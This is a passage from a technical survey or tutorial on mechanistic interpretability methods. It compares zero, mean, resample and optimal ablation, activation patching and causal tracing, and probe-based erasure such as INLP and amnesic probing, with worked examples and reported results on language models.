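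Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives conflicting signals. They argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion. All four methods delete all the information the component carries about the particular input, so if one method does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

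They prove that optimal ablation never does more damage on average than zero, mean or resampling ablation. Let g(a) be the average damage when the constant a replaces the activation. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so the damage from each is one value of g. Resampling draws a independently of the test input, so its average damage is an average of g over the values drawn. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes g, and neither a single value of g nor an average of its values can be below that minimum. In practice, gradient descent only approximates the minimum.

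On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, it causes about two thirds of the damage from mean-ablating a typical component.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the least harmful constant, may activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these. The constant can also carry information that is true of every task prompt. For example, if the search runs on indirect-object prompts, the constant can signal a repeated name. Optimal ablation therefore depends on its set of inputs, just as mean ablation does.

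### When the average isn't a typical value

Suppose a feature x takes the values 3 and −3 equally often, and a later unit computes ReLU(x − 1). The unit outputs 2 when x is 3 and 0 when x is −3, so its average output is 1. Resampling x preserves that average, because half the draws give 2 and half give 0. Mean ablation sets x to 0, and ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the unit outputs 0 on every input. An experimenter might attribute the resulting drop in performance to lost information about x, when part of it comes from the lower average output.

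Measured by the squared error in the unit's output, mean ablation and resampling do equal damage here. The mean gives an error of 4 when x was 3 and 0 when x was −3, an average of 2. Resampling gives the right output half the time and an error of 4 otherwise, which also averages 2. Setting x to the optimal constant, 2, makes the unit output 1 and halves the average error to 1. But the feature never equals 2 or its mean.

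Another problem arises with the seven days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced and equally common in the reference set, their mean is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day and does not represent any of them.

The effect of replacing an activation with the mean depends on how later layers read the circle. A layer that scores each day by its dot product with the activation gives all seven the same score at the centre, which is a reasonable way to represent not knowing the day. A layer that uses the angle gets no meaningful input, because the angle is undefined at the centre. Resampling always supplies a real day, but it is the wrong one six times out of seven.

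The mean also depends on the exact mix of inputs. If the reference set contains each day once plus a second Monday, the mean moves an eighth of the way from the centre towards Monday. A layer that uses only the angle would then treat every ablated prompt as Monday.

### How much circuit scores change

Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits under different ablations. For the indirect-object circuit, they started from Wang and colleagues' original method, which gave a score of 87%, and varied one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, though the difference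 was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more reference prompts, and they reproduced the 87% with a mean over only about four. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them. A mean over a single reference prompt is the same as a resampled activation.

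Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, and some exceeded 10,000%. One cause is division by a small number. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. Miller and colleagues consider averaging the percentages more natural, but it gives the most weight to prompts on which the model is almost undecided. Dividing the averages hides how poorly the circuit matches the model on single prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which used resample ablation, also found that this circuit can behave quite differently from the full model on ordinary task prompts.

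The second circuit completes Python documentation in a small attention-only transformer. The researchers who found it resampled whole heads and reported 58% accuracy for the circuit, compared with 56% for the full model. But when individual edges were ablated, accuracy was much higher with mean ablation than with resampling, so their confidence in the circuit could have depended on which method they used.

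Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. Gong and colleagues first ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, which placed a backup head above another head 60% of the time with zeros, 69% with resampling and 75% with means. Their own method, which ablates each head twice, did so 94% to 97% of the time across all three replacements.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band than on others, and the result depended on how activations were replaced. With resampling, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With mean ablation the advantage wasn't significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. The negative results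 are weaker evidence in the larger models, where zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing and the shared core of the circuits also failed under mean ablation.

### Is the mean a cheap substitute for resampling?

One commenter on Miller and colleagues' post asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The commenter thought the quantity of interest was the average output over all replacements, E[f(x, y)], where f is the model's output, x is the activations the experimenter keeps, and y is the activations they replace. Mean ablation averages the activations first and computes f(x, E[y]), which is the same only if f is linear in y. In the ReLU example, E[f(x, y)] is 1 and f(x, E[y]) is 0.

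The reply was that resampling takes no more compute than using a mean, since both substitute one vector for another, and that it biases the model towards a particular wrong answer. The commenter then explained that they had meant averaging the output over many resampled runs, which does take more compute. The output of a single resampled run can be far from that average, but repeating the test with new resamples brings the overall result closer to it. More reference prompts make the mean activation more precise but don't remove the error from averaging before the nonlinearity.

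The third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested illustrates the bias. It recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. When they mean-ablated the entire model, accuracy fell to roughly 33%, which is chance for three sports. Resampling instead reduced accuracy to 0%, and the circuit on its own also scored 0%. Each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the model always received evidence for a wrong answer.

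That 0% comes from how the prompts were paired, not from resampling itself. If the donors were drawn at random from all three sports, about a third would match the original athlete's sport, and the fully ablated model's accuracy should return to about a third. Pairing each prompt with one that has a different answer helps find which components distinguish the two. The mean or an unrestricted draw gives a fairer baseline for measuring how well the model does without some information.

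### What recent work uses

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean activations over altered prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits with mean ablation. It acknowledges the criticisms that the mean can push a model off-distribution, affect its performance unpredictably and remove variation the model needs, but argues that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching does.

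*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses counterfactual ablation. This is a form of resampling in which every prompt has a fixed partner that differs in a chosen respect. It sets each component to a value it actually takes on some input, and fixing the partners ensures that all methods are tested on the same task.

One of the benchmark's scores measures how far circuits of various sizes are from matching the full model, where 0 is the best possible score. Mueller and colleagues used the same search algorithm with different ablations to find circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer model, the scores were much closer, at 0.15 for counterfactual ablation, 0.18 for mean ablation and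 0.16 for optimal ablation.

Mueller and colleagues point out that counterfactual ablation has an advantage in this comparison because the benchmark also uses it to evaluate the circuits. They also trained a model to implement a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. On that model, the search ranked a true edge above a false one 78% of the time with mean ablation, 77% with optimal ablation and 73% with counterfactual ablation. Results from one small model aren't enough to show which method is best, but the large gap on GPT-2 small may be mostly due to using counterfactual ablation for both the search and the test.

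## Restoring activations in a corrupted or ablated run

Researchers use ablation to find edits that break a behaviour in a run where the model answers correctly, and restoration to find edits that bring the behaviour back in a run where it is already broken.

### Three runs and a score

The procedure takes three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
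2. Corrupted run: run it on an altered prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the altered prompt again, with a hook that replaces one chosen activation with the saved clean one.

For the indirect-object task, the altered prompt could be "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "John". The score is still logit(Mary) − logit(John). Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and 2 after the experimenter restores one head's output. The recovery is

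recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.6

A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Recovery can also fall outside this range. A patched score of 5 gives 1.2, and a patched score of −2 gives −0.2.

Like circuit scores for single prompts, recovery becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the corruption barely changes the output. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, limits this instability by capping recoveries at their 5th and 95th percentiles. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) instead keeps only prompts with a large enough gap between the two runs.

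The two prompts also need matching token positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupts prompts in several ways, including dropping words and adding distracting ones, but patches only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words. It excludes any pair whose token counts differ.

The recovery from restoring a clean activation is an upper limit only for corrections that try to reproduce that activation. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) restores one attention or MLP output at a time in models processing a damaged image, and argues that no correction at that location could do better than the clean activation. But if a head adds 3 to the logit difference in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, restoring it gives the recovery of 0.6 above, while making it add 5 would bring the recovery to 1.

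### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

The same pair of prompts allows the reverse experiment, in which the experimenter runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoration denoising. The matching score is the share of the behaviour that the insertion removes:

loss = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

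*reward-lens* (2026), a library for reward models (models that score responses), uses noising by default. It treats the preferred response as clean and the rejected one as corrupted, so a score of 1 means the inserted activation removed the model's whole preference.

If a component adds 3 more to the logit difference on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, its score is 0.6 in both experiments. The scores differ when one component's effect depends on another's. Suppose components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. In an AND circuit, the logit difference is 4 if A and B both have their clean values, and −1 otherwise. In an OR circuit, it is 4 if at least one of them has its clean value, and −1 otherwise. In an additive circuit, A and B each contribute half of the gap between −1 and 4.

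| Circuit | Recovery from restoring A alone | Loss from corrupting A alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values for B are the same. Restoring A in the AND circuit has no effect because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A in the OR circuit has no effect because B is still clean. Patching C has the full effect in every case. An experimenter who only restores activations would therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only inserts corrupted activations would miss them in the OR circuit.

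If restoring an activation in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, Heimersheim and Nanda describe that activation as sufficient to restore the behaviour. If corrupting an activation in a clean run breaks the behaviour, they describe it as necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither finding implies the other. The first shows sufficiency only given everything the corrupted prompt left intact, and the second shows necessity only while everything else stays clean.

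Restoring a single activation can be enough to recover the clean output because that activation already reflects what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, restoring only the head's output fails because the word at the second position is still wrong, but restoring only the neuron's output works because it was computed from clean inputs. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings all matter.

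Real models seem to contain both structures. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for the connections that matter to the indirect-object task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. When they removed connections into the same component, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up, whereas AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

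The labels depend on how many connections each search returns. If one search returns far more than the other, it will include additive connections that the other missed, which will look like AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two searches return about the same number. Combining the searches gave more complete circuits, but these did not match the full model's output any better than circuits found by noising alone.

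Most circuit-finding algorithms use noising, and some find half of an OR circuit by accident. An algorithm that tests components in turn might corrupt A and leave it corrupted because performance doesn't drop. B is now essential, so the algorithm keeps it. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Two searches of the same model can therefore return different circuits if they test components in different orders.

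### Causal tracing

Restoration became a common tool after Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study where GPT models recall facts. Their version, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains it with the prompt "The capital of Canada is". The experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "Canada", so that the model no longer answers "Ottawa", and then restores the clean activation at one layer and position. The effect is

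P(Ottawa after restoring) − P(Ottawa with noise)

According to *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), Meng and colleagues scaled the noise to the standard deviation of the model's input embeddings. Later studies usually use three times that deviation. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject.

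Zhang and Nanda (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023) tested how much patching results depend on the corruption method. They compared adding noise to the embeddings with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noisy embeddings are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, whereas replacing the subject gives an ordinary prompt.

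For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last subject token. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but hardly peaked at all when they replaced tokens. The peak under noise stayed two to five times as high as under token replacement when they varied the number of layers restored together. They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

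They also tried both corruptions on the indirect-object task, changing the second "John" and restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the measure, each corruption detected 6 of the 13 heads in the main classes that Wang and colleagues had found, but not the same six:

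| Heads | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Heads that detect a repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which help to detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. In the clean run, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. That alone isn't strong evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working one might also attend to both names if it lacked information about which was repeated. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the output of the heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the whole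 logit difference under token replacement (a recovery of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it under noise.

The results can depend as much on which word the experimenter changes as on how they change it. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every method detected all three name movers.

Their experiments covered only the restoring direction, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had largely stopped using noise, partly because the model can still answer correctly when the noise is slightly weaker. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still used noise on four models and again found an important site at the last subject token, mostly in early and middle MLP layers. A gradient-based estimate and a test that disabled MLP blocks pointed to the same region. These results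 support the location that Meng and colleagues proposed, but they don't show how sharp the peak would be under token replacement.

Other findings about location haven't carried over from one model to the next. In the study of damaged images, restoring the first MLP block's activations in Qwen2.5-VL-3B reversed most of the damage from blurring. In Ovis2-4B, the component with the largest effect was at the very end of the image encoder.

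### The metric and the window

Meng and colleagues measured probability, which can hide components that lower the right answer's score. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a fall of 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, so it went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the corrupted probability was only 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected. Both were still detectable using the logit difference.

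The metric can also change which tokens seem to matter. In runs corrupted with noise, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at different subject tokens. The last token's total was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. The evidence for the last subject token's importance, a central part of the original claim, is therefore weaker in logits than in probabilities.

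Later work has mostly followed their advice to use logits. The study of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many MLP blocks, uses the true answer's logit minus a chosen false answer's logit as its score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, also uses a logit-based score because it changes more smoothly from patch to patch.

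Restoring a window of several layers also makes a peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda tested this using noise for corruption and probability as the metric. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as restoring each layer alone and adding the effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

In an AND circuit, for example, two layers that each score 0 alone can score 1 together. Restoring a whole window also prevents its later layers from passing on corrupted information that the earlier ones left in the stream. A high score for a window therefore describes the layers' combined effect and doesn't show that the middle layer stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

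### What differs between the two prompts

Restoring an activation can have an effect only if it differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

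In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a small transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts it when the first position is hidden. The researchers hid the first position in the clean run and a later position in the corrupted run. Restoring the last layer's attention output at the hidden position fully recovered the preference for methionine, while restoring activations at a special marker before the start of the protein had little effect. Yet when the researchers zeroed the content that the important attention heads copy from that marker, the model predicted methionine in only 1.8% of the sequences where it had previously done so. The model needs the marker, but the marker's activation is almost the same in both runs, so restoring it changes little.

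On the indirect-object task, the choice of altered prompt determines what we can conclude from a positive result. In the clean prompt, "Mary" is both the indirect object and the second name.

| Altered prompt | What restoration can locate |
|---|---|
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | The indirect object's name and position together |
| "Mary and John … Mary gave" | Its name, because it is still the second one mentioned |
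| "Alice and Bob … Alice gave" | The values of the names, within the same sentence structure |
| "John and Mary … Alice gave" | Whether the prompt repeats a name at all |

For prompts like the ones tested, a recovery of 0.6 with the first altered prompt is thus evidence that the restored activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". It doesn't show whether the activation encodes the name, its position or both, or whether the component computed that information itself. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching finds where a signal starts to affect the behaviour, which can be a place that only passes on or combines signals.

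### Putting back parts of an ablated run

An experimenter can also break the behaviour by ablation and leave the prompt alone. One replaces a broad set of activations with their means over a chosen reference set, puts groups of them back, and measures

recovery = (restored − ablated) / (clean − ablated)

Suppose the clean logit difference is 4, and mean-ablating groups A, B and C together lowers it to 0. Restoring different combinations gives:

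| Groups restored | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 1 |

Suppose activation groups A and B form an AND circuit that adds 2 logits only when both are restored, and group C independently adds another 2. If the experimenter restored one group at a time, A and B would seem useless. If they restored the groups cumulatively, the gain from the pair would appear with whichever of A and B was restored second. Only testing every combination shows that the two work together, but the number of combinations doubles with each added group, reaching 32 for five groups.

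In the last row of the table, every ablated activation has its clean value again. Each remaining component therefore receives its clean input and computes its clean output, so the model must reproduce the clean run. This makes the row a useful check on the code, but not a finding. The evidence comes from smaller combinations, both those that recover most of the behaviour and those that don't.

An experimenter can restore an ablated group by inserting its saved clean output, or by no longer ablating it and letting it compute a new output from the current residual stream. These methods can give different results. Suppose A, B and C are all ablated in the AND circuit where A and B feed C. Inserting C's saved output fully restores the behaviour because that output already reflects A and B, but letting C compute again does not restore it because C's inputs are still missing.

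Jedryszek and Crook used the second way, but with zeros instead of means, replacing every attention and MLP output at the hidden position except those of chosen heads. The model predicted methionine for 50% of sequences with only one head from the first layer active, 5% with only one head from the last layer active, and 100% with both active. Adding the two heads' outputs without letting the first head's output reach the second gave only 15%, so the later head needs the earlier one's output to determine where it attends.

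Which components suffice also depends on how many positions the experimenter ablates. Restoring the two heads was enough when Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components only at the hidden position. When they zeroed them at every position, the smallest sufficient set was usually three early MLP blocks plus the last layer's attention. Those MLP blocks act at the start marker, where the first test had left them intact.

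### Pairs of residual streams

Peng and colleagues applied ablation and restoration to the model with four parallel residual streams that they had trained, which has 781 million parameters. At one layer, they set two streams to zero and then restored one of the two from saved activations, while holding the matrices that mix the streams at their original values. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They chose it for their patching experiments because the model knew few facts: only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their check. For the restorations, the score was

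recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream ablated) / (KL with both ablated)

The averages over layers were:

| Pair of streams | Restoring the lower-numbered stream | Restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, because either one restores most of the loss, and that stream 3 can make up for stream 1 but not the reverse. They find no pair that behaves like an AND circuit, in which neither stream alone helps.

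Both streams in a pair are at the same layer, so restoring one is the same as ablating only the other. A high recovery can therefore mean that the restored stream compensates for the missing one or, more simply, that the missing one didn't matter much. When stream 1 stays ablated, recovery is between 81% and 84% whichever stream is restored, which suggests that the model depends on stream 1 less than on the others.

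Measuring recovery with KL divergence also makes the streams look more redundant than they are. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams contribute different information, but ablating either one shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction. Ablating both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, so restoring either one recovers 75%. Zeroing two of four streams may be too large a change for this approximation, but recoveries of 75% and 81% still aren't enough to establish that streams 0 and 2 hold the same information.

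### Repair in one prompt and transfer to another

When restoring a component's activation repairs a model's behaviour, researchers sometimes take this as evidence that the component carries a particular computation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested that inference on attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke checked whether zeroing a head damages the behaviour, whether a linear probe can decode the task from the head's activation, whether restoring the activation repairs the damage, and whether moving the activation into another prompt also moves the computation.

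In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 when the task was adding and subtracting clock times, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. For the leading head, restoring the clean activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. So this head contributes mainly while the model processes the prompt.

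Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it even more, by 1.338. The activation evidently carried something general about the source prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

Among the heads and sets of heads for which Quirke lists transfer results, eight each repaired at least 82% of the damage when he restored them at the prompt's tokens. None of the eight transferred a computation cleanly. In the transfer tests, each had almost no effect, moved the answer the wrong way, or did no better than the controls.

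Restoring an activation is a weak test of what it represents because it brings back everything the activation held, including word identity, position and format. If a head is ablated at every token, restoring it at the prompt's tokens gives the same run as ablating it only at the answer's tokens. The comparison shows at which tokens the model depends on the head, but not what the head represents.

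The failed transfers don't prove that the heads carry no such computation. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked whether his method could detect a transferable state where one was known to exist. Adding a known task vector to the residual stream of an ambiguous prompt raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. He also trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, an edit overrode the operation in the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. In the other two runs, the model had formed no strong, compact state to transfer.

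## Testing whether the model needs a piece of information

Restoring a whole activation can't isolate one piece of information, so a researcher interested in a particular piece can instead try to delete it and see whether the model still does the task. The usual test has three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that reads the information from the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the model again with a hook that removes the part of the stream along the probe's direction (directional ablation).
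3. Measure how far accuracy on the task falls.

Researchers commonly take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical case in a language model with 80 layers. The researchers removed a direction that produces a behaviour they call derailing. They removed it at every layer, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. In two splits of the data, derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5 out of 50. When they removed a random direction instead, 19 and 23 responses derailed. The behaviour therefore depends on that direction in particular. This doesn't show that the model needs the information the direction carries, because the same information may also lie elsewhere in the stream.

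### Why the information can survive

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with an activation that stores a quantity y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose an activation stores y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still recover y exactly from the second entry. Task accuracy falls sharply if later layers read the first entry and doesn't change if they read the second. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

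A probe that weights both entries equally would avoid this particular failure, since removing the direction (1, 1) leaves (0, 0). But information can survive even without a second copy. In the earlier two-entry stream, h = s(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8), the probe weights for s were (1, −0.75). Removing the direction of those weights leaves

h′ = (0.6s + t)(0.6, 0.8)

The edited stream still contains s, now mixed with t. If t varies much less than s, a new probe can read s almost as well as before. Removing the writing direction, (1, 0), would have left (0, 0.8t), which does not contain s.

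As a check, Jiang fits a new probe on the edited activations. The main experiments used small four-layer networks of five types: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Each type learned three tasks, with four training runs per task. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. In Dyck-2, it outputs how many brackets are open in a sequence with two types of bracket.

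The refitted probes recovered their accuracy. At the transformer's first layer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. At Mamba's last layer on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, accuracy after removing one direction stayed within 0.02 of its starting value.

But the same edit reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third on Dyck-2 and by at most 4.9% on Parity and S₃. The parity is the answer the networks have to give, so they must need it. The usual reading of these results is therefore wrong, because it implies that the networks need the bracket depth but hardly need the parity.

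The result of a single-direction ablation can also be meaningless if the direction carries too little of the activations' variance. Jiang scaled each entry of the activations to the same variance before fitting the probes, and converting the probe weights back to the original scale favours entries that hardly vary. In a Mamba-130M fine-tuned on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it barely changed the residual stream, so the measured drop of 0.02% gives no evidence about what the model uses.

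The choice of layer can also determine the result. On Dyck-2, probes reached 1.000 at several consecutive layers, so those layers tied for best. For the four-layer Mamba, the third layer was selected in two training runs, where the ablation reduced performance by 12–14%, and the fourth in the other two, where it caused no reduction. Jiang avoids having to break such ties by taking the earliest layer whose probe is within half a percentage point of the best.

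### Iterative nullspace projection

If one removal leaves the information readable, the obvious remedy is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to strip attributes such as gender from word representations. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions of its weights from every activation.
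3. Fit a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, or when a fixed budget runs out.
5. Combine all the removed directions into one subspace, which a single projection can then delete.

On h = (y, y), the first round might remove the first entry, and the second round would then remove the other.

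Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The accuracy of a linear classifier at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. INLP removes what linear classifiers can find, so a transformer's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still be able to use the information that remains.

### Amnesic probing

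Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this erasure to test what information a model uses. They erased a grammatical property from the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the experiments below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

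| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The random directions are a control, since any large deletion does damage. Erasing parts of speech hurt BERT's word prediction far more than an equally large random deletion. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the random deletion did nearly as much damage, so the drop to 7.1% accuracy is weak evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations. The start of a phrase was easy to read from the activations, but BERT predicted words just as well without it.

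Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the erasure removed more than the property. They gave the true label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the erasure had also removed something else. (Retraining with the extra input raised accuracy by 3–4 points even without an erasure, which explains how it could end above 94%.)

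When the researchers hid each word and erased its part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". At 12,700 places where a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark belonged, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. Losing part-of-speech information would cause these errors, but general damage would also push predictions toward nouns and verbs, because most of the vocabulary consists of content words.

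Later layers can recover information erased at an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, because those layers had made the information linearly readable again.

### What repeated removal cost

Jiang combined this method with the refit check and applied it to the small networks and to two fine-tuned pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The measure is the relative drop,

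relative drop = (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

where each term is an accuracy on the task. If a model scores 98% on Parity, where guessing gives 50%, a relative drop of 0.71 leaves it at about 64%. The results for the pretrained models, averaged over four fine-tuning runs, were:

| Task and model | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop for random subspaces of equal size |
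|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.418 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.492 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.103 |

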